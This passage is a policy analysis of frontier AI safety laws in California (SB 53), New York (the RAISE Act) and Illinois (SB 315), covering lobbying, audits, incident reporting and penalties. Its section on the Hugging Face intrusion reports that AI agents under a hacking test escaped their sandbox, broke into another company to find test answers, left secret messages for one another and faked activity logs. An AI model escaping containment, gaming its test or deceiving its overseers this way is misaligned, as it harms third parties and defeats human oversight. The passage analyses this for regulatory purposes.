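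The staff didn't say which opponent had asked for which change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The governor may also have influenced the cuts. Wiener later said he had "worked very hard with the governor" on a bill Newsom would sign, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. There isn't enough evidence to attribute the loss of the audits to any one group or to the governor.

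The three business groups used the expert report to argue against the bill. They quoted its warning that small companies can build risky models, and complained that SB 53 concentrated on large ones. This was a fair reading of the report, though the complaint is somewhat at odds with an amendment that spared more companies and was presented as meeting opponents' concerns. The groups also claimed that the report warned against disclosure as detailed as the summaries of internal risk. But the passage they quoted was about revealing specific vulnerabilities before anyone could fix them, and SB 53 sends the summaries to Cal OES in confidence.

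The bill went back to the committee on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended it. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each, for a total of eight minutes of main testimony on the final version. The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

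### A standard the developer writes itself

Bauer-Kahan explained in July that under the bill, developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and, after publishing them, "will have to follow them". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. In a case about the framework, he only has to show that the company broke its own rules, not that it was careless.

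This design suits a young science because companies can change their methods without waiting for a new law. If legislators had written the best safety tests of 2025 into the statute, developers might now be spending time on outdated tests. Disclosure also lets researchers compare what different companies promise. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that developers might otherwise have growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. SB 53 still allows companies to cut back, but requires them to do so publicly.

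The design's weakness is that a poor framework can satisfy it. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until two outside laboratories have tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and another writes that it "considers outside testing where appropriate". If both release a model without any outside test, only the first has broken its framework and could be fined, even though its promise was more useful. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time. The committee's staff described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, which suggests that a developer could comply by honestly reporting that it does very little.

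Developers can also lower a standard they have published. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes the new framework and a justification, which no state official can reject for being weak.

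Supporters can answer that the law makes a bad framework public, so customers, insurers and a jury in a negligence case may read it. Legislators also wrote in their findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". But the findings don't require developers to take due care, and without audits the attorney general will mostly learn of broken promises from employees, journalists or accidents.

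Anthropic said the bill put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, but the bill had lost most of its verification provisions by the time it passed. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies concerned, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. The business groups called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes, but the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

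### The first year under the law

More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. The law makes compliance hard to check. Anyone can read a company's framework, but outsiders usually can't see whether its engineers follow it. Cal OES doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027, and the summary must leave out companies' names. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection scheduled a review of the law for 27 October 2026, according to its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

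### The Hugging Face intrusion

The law's most serious test so far began at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages.

According to OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. AI-assisted automated monitoring first detected it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*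 (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was obliged to report this to the state. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for that kind of incident in July and found each of them uncertain.

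SB 53's exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes only a test designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also thought this condition was arguably met.

They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence appeared in late August, when the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

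The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered it the hardest to meet because the harm was so limited. But one could reasonably argue that it was met, since legislators defined catastrophic risk to include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. A clause about increased risk would also have little purpose if it applied only after a disaster.

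Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a sensible general rule, but a government would want to learn from an incident in which a model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company.

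The final text counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. This limit probably came from the September 2025 amendments, since the staff's list shows that legislators had narrowed some categories in this way to satisfy opponents. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring companies to report a loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They also point out that the duty to report depends on whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous it was, which a company may not know until somebody investigates.

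Even a mandatory report might have given the state very little information, because it can be so short. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much more. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems, its representative Kyla Guru told legislators (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

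Voluntary disclosure has limits too. OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin, whose organization sponsored both of Wiener's bills, argues that mandatory audits under SB 1047 could have helped. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would have come too late, because they were not due to start until 2030.

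OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53, and a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to pass a new law to change which incidents companies must report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

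Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI in early October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

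CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit is based on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, and doesn't mention SB 53. Attorney General Bonta could bring these claims because complying with SB 53 doesn't exempt a developer from its duties under other laws. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. These promises resemble the false statements SB 53 prohibits, but under SB 53 he would have to connect them to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI could argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

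OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The older laws also offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks, since SB 53 provides only a fine for breaches of its disclosure and reporting rules. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so he would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53.

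## The RAISE Act: New York's law before and after amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul then got the sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, to replace most of it with the text of California's SB 53, which has no such ban.

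### Three versions of the Act

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version both houses passed on 12 June. The table compares that version with the original bill, also published by the Senate, and the amended law Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

| Point | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
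|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Covers employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |
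| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the developer's total computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Universities | Exempt when doing academic research | The same | Exemption only for those in New York, plus the Empire AI research consortium |
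| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before the final vote, months before Hochul's rewrite. An intermediate version published by the New York State Senate still had both, but the June text has no audit clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) both list an annual audit among the duties in the law Hochul signed in December 2025, which places the loss of the audits at the wrong stage of the process.

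The penalties also changed twice. The original bill set the maximum for a first violation at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing. The June text replaced this with a fixed $10 million, which lowered the maximum only for developers that had spent more than $200 million. The maximum is now $1 million. For a company that had spent $2 billion, it fell from $100 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

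Under the amended law, as in California, a start-up that spends $300 million on training before it earns anything has only the lighter duties. The June text would have covered that company fully, which is why the sponsors preferred a test based on computing cost. But their test had the same weakness as SB 1047's. If a profitable company trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $60 million, the June text would not have treated the model as a frontier model. The amended law gives that company the full duties.

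Hochul also removed a clause on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors had included it to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. One of her sources exaggerated in complaining that the governor's office "just let China off the hook". Under the June text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million, but its developer had duties only after spending $100 million on frontier models in total. A company whose only frontier model was one it distilled for $6 million would have had no duties even with the clause.

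### What the release ban would have done

The June text barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop a violation, but the amended law does not include that power.

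Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the ban as applying when a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk. The wording was broader and didn't mention the company's tests, so a developer that tested carelessly and found nothing could still have broken the law. The ban therefore addressed the main weakness of SB 53, that a developer can comply by following a poor framework.

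In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This is a fair criticism of the ban. The New York legislators never explained what made a risk unreasonable, whereas SB 1047 at least listed factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. But Hochul could have asked for a definition instead of deleting the ban.

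Legislators had also weakened the ban before June by changing when a developer would be held responsible for other people's crimes. In the original bill, it was enough that the developer's activities made the crime substantially easier or more likely. The June text required the crime to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a model's release created a 2% chance of a biological attack, the developer's lawyers could have argued that the attack was foreseeable but not probable, so the ban didn't apply. A judge might have read the phrase more broadly, but the ban would probably have worked better against models that act on their own than against misuse by terrorists.

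The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a lower casualty threshold than the original act's. It also drops the "probable consequence" condition, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. However, the definition now determines only what developers must disclose and report.

### Signing a bill on condition that it changes

Hochul changed the Act through a chapter amendment, New York's procedure for signing a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. By custom, lawmakers don't send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, so she can wait until December to decide on a controversial one. MultiState reports that Hochul has negotiated changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her. No formal rule requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes, but it has never tested what would happen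 if it refused.

On 8 December 2025, Hochul asked for the RAISE Act to be sent to her, which gave her until 19 December to decide, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Her draft replaced the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Sources told City & State that she had presented it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a veto looked likely if neither side compromised. The two sides reached a deal, and she signed the June text on the last day.

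Legislators still had to vote on the changes in public. They introduced the amending bill on 8 January 2026, and it became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). But the sponsors and leaders had already agreed to it, so a legislator who wanted to restore the release ban would have had to ask colleagues to break a deal with the governor. The decisive drafting had taken place privately in less than two weeks, and outsiders knew what was in Hochul's draft only because people leaked it to reporters.

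The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force from 19 March 2026. The amendment came eight days later, so New York formally had a ban on releasing dangerous frontier models in the meantime.

### Who influenced the rewrite

The known negotiators were Hochul's office, the two sponsors and legislative leaders. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. He also said the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", and singled out the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His account is good evidence of lobbying during the talks, although he had an interest in blaming others for a compromise he had accepted.

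Tech:NYC, New York City's technology trade association, publicly asked for a law like California's. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that matching frameworks in the two states would create "a national standard". Yet Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, and that Hochul's draft went further than the association had asked. The association declined to comment, so it isn't clear how much of the draft it wanted.

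Other industry groups opposed the bill outright. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against it before it passed and then pressed Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, Lapowsky reports. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also concentrated their lobbying in the state on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

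Supporters and opponents of the bill both raised money for Hochul's 2026 reelection campaign while she was considering it. Bores co-hosted an October event, attended by prominent AI experts, that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen, of The American Prospect, reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, also held fundraisers. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision so she could collect from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions". The fundraisers show that both sides had access to the governor, but they don't show that donations determined the result.

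The influence of expert opinion is harder to trace, because the June text has no findings and cites no expert or study. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill and found that 73 supported it, including some from independent AI experts. The letters show that the sponsors had informed allies, but the count does not measure the quality of the evidence in them. Polls also put public support at 84%.

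Hochul's rewrite added one idea more clearly linked to expert advice, which was to let members of the public report incidents. The June text had only required developers to report them. New York took the combination of developer and public reporting from SB 53, and California's committee staff had credited it to the expert working group.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), made him its first major target. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It released its first attack ad the week Hochul's draft became public and called the RAISE Act part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

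The timing led one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources to guess that "the super PAC scared her". The guess is plausible, since Hochul was facing an election herself. Most of the spending came after she signed the Act, so it cannot explain the December deal, though the threat of it might. Leading the Future had spent more than $7 million on ads against Bores by the June 2026 primary, according to Newsday (2026), and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the total at roughly $8 million.

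Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. The attacks prompted groups linked to Anthropic to respond, so AI industry money was spent on both sides, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and of a Michael Bloomberg-backed super PAC that spent $10 million. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) therefore warned against reading the result as a simple victory for AI money. Nationally, groups favoring AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, and their opponents had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

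### A lost safeguard or a common standard?

Critics of the rewrite argue that New York gave up its strongest provision and got little in return. Large developers already had to meet nearly identical requirements in California. As Lapowsky points out, copying SB 53 mainly gave a second attorney general the power to punish the same violations.

The amendment made the incident rules much less useful as an early warning. Under the June text, a developer had to report stolen model weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, as in California, the developer must report the theft only if someone is killed or injured. The San Francisco Public Press describes the new system as reporting after a disaster. This is mostly right, but a model that deceives its developer can still trigger a report before anyone is hurt.

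Hochul defended the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews, a reporter for the privacy association IAPP. Tech:NYC welcomed it for the same reason. Separate definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a reportable incident would have made lawyers repeat much of their work without making any model safer. Cooley's lawyers think companies can now use one compliance program for both states if they allow for the remaining differences.

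The case for a common standard justifies matching the definitions and documents much better than it justifies dropping the ban. A developer can both publish the framework California requires and refrain from releasing a dangerous model in New York. The ban would have been harmful if it made a developer withhold a useful model because nobody knew what "unreasonable" meant, but that is an objection to vague law, and it would apply even if New York were the only state with an AI statute. Hochul also accepted a reporting deadline different from California's, so she evidently didn't consider complete uniformity essential.

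### Where New York is stricter than California

The sponsors negotiated several changes to Hochul's draft, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period can begin as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each, three times California's limit.

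New York's law requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" catastrophic risk, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck doubts that the change of verb matters much. Requiring detail could be more useful, because the attorney general can seek a fine if a company fails to publish a compliant framework. A framework that only promises outside testing "where appropriate" might not be detailed enough to comply.

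The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53. It may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring more information after an incident. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had criticized the June text for giving state officials too much authority. The amended law reduces the penalties they can seek but gives them more power to add reporting and publication requirements. It does not clearly let them set a minimum level of safety.

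New York also requires registration. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its major owners. For a private company, those owners include anyone who has owned at least 5% at any time in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or it transfers ownership of the model.

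The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, though other penalties may apply. The office will publish a list of registered developers, but the law gives it no power to refuse registration because a model is unsafe.

California's law still protects whistleblowers more strongly, because the RAISE Act has no section on them. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press in January 2026 that "the battle over AI safety is only just beginning". He has since introduced a bill, published by the New York State Senate, that would have outside verifiers check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

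## SB 315: Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028. Most of the act's other provisions come from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Legislators in both states had included outside audits in their bills but removed them before the final vote.

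### The smaller additions

Illinois copied its reporting deadlines from New York. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enrolled text of SB 315, requires developers to send the 72-hour reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

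SB 315's main new whistleblower protection is a sentence in Illinois's general Whistleblower Act that forbids employers to retaliate against any employee, including those outside the safety team, who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it covers a report to an auditor or even a journalist. SB 315 also requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine counts these internal channels among the distinctive features, but SB 53 already requires almost the same process.

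SB 315 seems to cite the wrong section in its public-records exemption for whistleblowers' reports. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, so those reports may have to rely on another exemption.

SB 315 also prevents cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Many Illinois cities have "home rule", which lets them legislate on local matters unless the state reserves a subject for itself. The clause in the enrolled text mentions only frontier models, so Chicago could probably still regulate software that landlords use to screen tenants. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the clause more broadly, as reserving AI regulation in general.

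### The audit, step by step

A developer chooses its own auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm or a cybersecurity company could therefore qualify if it had worked with such specialists.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Legislators didn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count, but a separate consulting contract might not. Legislators also didn't limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer or bar the firm's staff from taking jobs there afterwards.

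The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a safety test would have to persuade the developer that this was reasonably necessary.

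The audit clause covers only the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements, though Latham & Watkins describes the audit more broadly as a check of compliance with the act's requirements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor will still see some of the work on incidents, because a framework must explain how the developer responds to them.

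The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and security details. Officials may never see the full report unless they obtain it another way, such as through a lawsuit.

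An adverse finding has no automatic consequence. It is not itself a violation, and the developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations or withdraw its model. The attorney general could use the finding as evidence that the company broke its own framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If the company then told the public that it had complied, he could also sue over a misleading statement. Skipping the audit is also a violation, but the penalty the first time is at most $1 million, which a very large company might prefer to a damaging report.

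The first audits may not cover much, because Illinois's framework requirement also starts on 1 January 2028. An auditor who began work that month would find almost no record of compliance with it. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first report.

### Why a weak framework can pass

NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) describes the audits as meant to evaluate catastrophic risks. The law firm Akerman more accurately explains that auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

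Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 100 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses and to release the model if it gets fewer than 95 right. A model gets 94, and the developer releases it. The auditor can confirm that the developer asked the questions, recorded the score and applied its rule. The developer has complied with its framework, even though a virologist might find a score of 94 alarming.

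A second developer promises a 12-week trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, but ends it after 10 weeks. Its auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, even though the company learned far more about the danger than the first developer.

Every framework must explain how the developer reviews whether its precautions are adequate. An auditor can check that the review took place, but can't overrule its conclusion. Auditors have a little more room for judgment when they assess internal controls. They could, for example, criticize a company whose head of safety had no power to delay a release. Judging the precautions themselves would require an adequacy assessment, which the FRONTIER Act would assign to licensed verifiers.

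A compliance audit can still catch broken promises that might go unnoticed under SB 53. But it also gives developers another reason to make vague promises, because an auditor is much more likely to notice when they break a specific one.

### What changed in May

Illinois legislators often keep placeholder bills to fill in later, and SB 315 had been one since January 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had an earlier bill with the same name as the final act, but the official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) does not mention an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which she filed on 11 May 2026, replaced the placeholder with a full frontier AI law that included annual audits. She filed three more amendments between 19 and 21 May, and the Senate adopted all four on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

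| Point | Amendment of 11 May | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, with access to frontier safety specialists |
| Conflicts and fees | No rule | No financial interest; no fee tied to the result |
| What the report must identify | Any noncompliance found | Material deviations |
| State's access to the report | Everything except what federal law requires the developer to remove | Developer may also remove trade secrets and security details |
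| Equivalent federal rules | Could replace Illinois's incident rules | Could replace the whole act, but only if they also require audits |

The rules on competence and conflicts made the audit more credible. Most of the other changes, especially the extra year and the wider redactions, made the audit easier for developers. Nobody has publicly explained who asked for each change. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that the talks were private and included Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. Legislators wrote no findings into the act and cited no expert or study in it, so readers cannot trace the influence of evidence from its text.

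The House passed the Senate's text without amending it, so witness testimony to the House committee on 26 May did not change the bill's wording.

### Who gave evidence, and what witness slips add

The Senate held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, and the House held its own in early May, according to Moore. Lawmakers therefore heard a good deal about AI but had little time to question anyone about the wording of the audit clause. The Senate Executive Committee approved 33 amendments to various bills at its 13 May hearing, including the first amendment to SB 315, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Executive Hearing Details* (2026). The SB 315 amendment passed 13 to 0, while 25 of the others passed 9 to 4.

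At the House hearing, one witness warned that advanced AI could already help inexperienced people trying to make biological weapons. An opponent complained that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". According to NPR Illinois, industry groups mostly accepted the bill's goals and concentrated on the audit. Critics also questioned why some of the safety reports and audit materials would be exempt from the public records law. Supporters answered that publishing them could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. The committee approved the bill 12 to 0.

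People who don't testify can file a witness slip, an online form that registers their position on a bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Executive Create Witness Slip* (2026) has fields for a name, address, employer and job title, and people can file it without an account. The committee's page for the 13 May hearing shows how each vote went, but not who filed slips or how many supported SB 315.

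Even a full count of witness slips would be weak evidence. A slip records which side someone is on, and an AI researcher's slip counts the same as one from a person who clicked a link in a campaign email. Legislators can use slips to see which organizations care about a bill, but they need testimony to learn the reasons behind those organizations' positions.

### Why hardly anyone voted against it

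The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. The margins were probably so wide mainly because the sponsors had first reached agreement with the largest companies. They had also left the most divisive subjects, child safety and liability for catastrophes, to other bills. House Speaker Emanuel Welch, a Democrat, and the Republican leader, Tony McCombie, then made it politically safer for members to vote yes by signing on as co-sponsors on the day of the House vote.

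These totals are good evidence of a successful bargain, but they don't show that 110 representatives had studied the audit clause, which reached the House less than a week before they voted.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Moore that the company would prefer national standards. She said that until Congress acted, laws like those in California, New York and Illinois were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". This reason is plausible because a law so close to California's would cost OpenAI little extra. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers followed the other two states at the urging of industry lobbyists.

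Anthropic also endorsed SB 315, though it had supported a stricter House bill that would have required child protection plans for chatbots. Edly-Allen had sponsored the Senate version of that bill. She told Moore that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations.

### The rival bill on liability

OpenAI had also backed SB 3444, the bill that would have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it, and the company's head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

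Law professors Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil were just as critical. Lior told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual standards for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that proving a developer had acted intentionally would be very hard. Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little. OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses.

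The bill never received a committee vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. SB3444's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, became a co-sponsor of SB 315 the following week. It's unclear whether OpenAI gave up the liability shield in the negotiations or the shield lacked votes.

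SB 315 contains no such protection. It creates no private right of action, but like SB 53 it leaves victims free to sue for negligence. A published audit report that described serious failings might help them.

### Are there enough auditors?

The trade association NetChoice objected mainly that frontier model audits have no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods (NetChoice, 2026). Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls the audit an "impossible compliance obligation". NetChoice warned that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million, but that maximum applies only to repeat violations. It also objected that the term "unreasonable catastrophic risk" is vague, but the duties and definitions in the final text do not use it.

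Its stronger point is that legislators told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that refers to an established set of rules in financial accounting but has no equivalent for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins also expect few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

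The audit's limited scope makes the problem easier to solve. Checking whether a company ran a promised test and who approved the release is fairly ordinary audit work, and an audit firm can hire specialists for the technical questions. A handful of audit teams might be enough, because few models pass the American compute threshold and auditors will therefore have few clients.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find, but it doesn't define what a competent audit of a frontier model involves. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to be on a registry, and California's SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

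### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

It is harder for auditors to be independent when they have so few potential clients. A firm that audits two developers loses half of that business if one leaves. Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still punish a harsh auditor by hiring a different one the next year.

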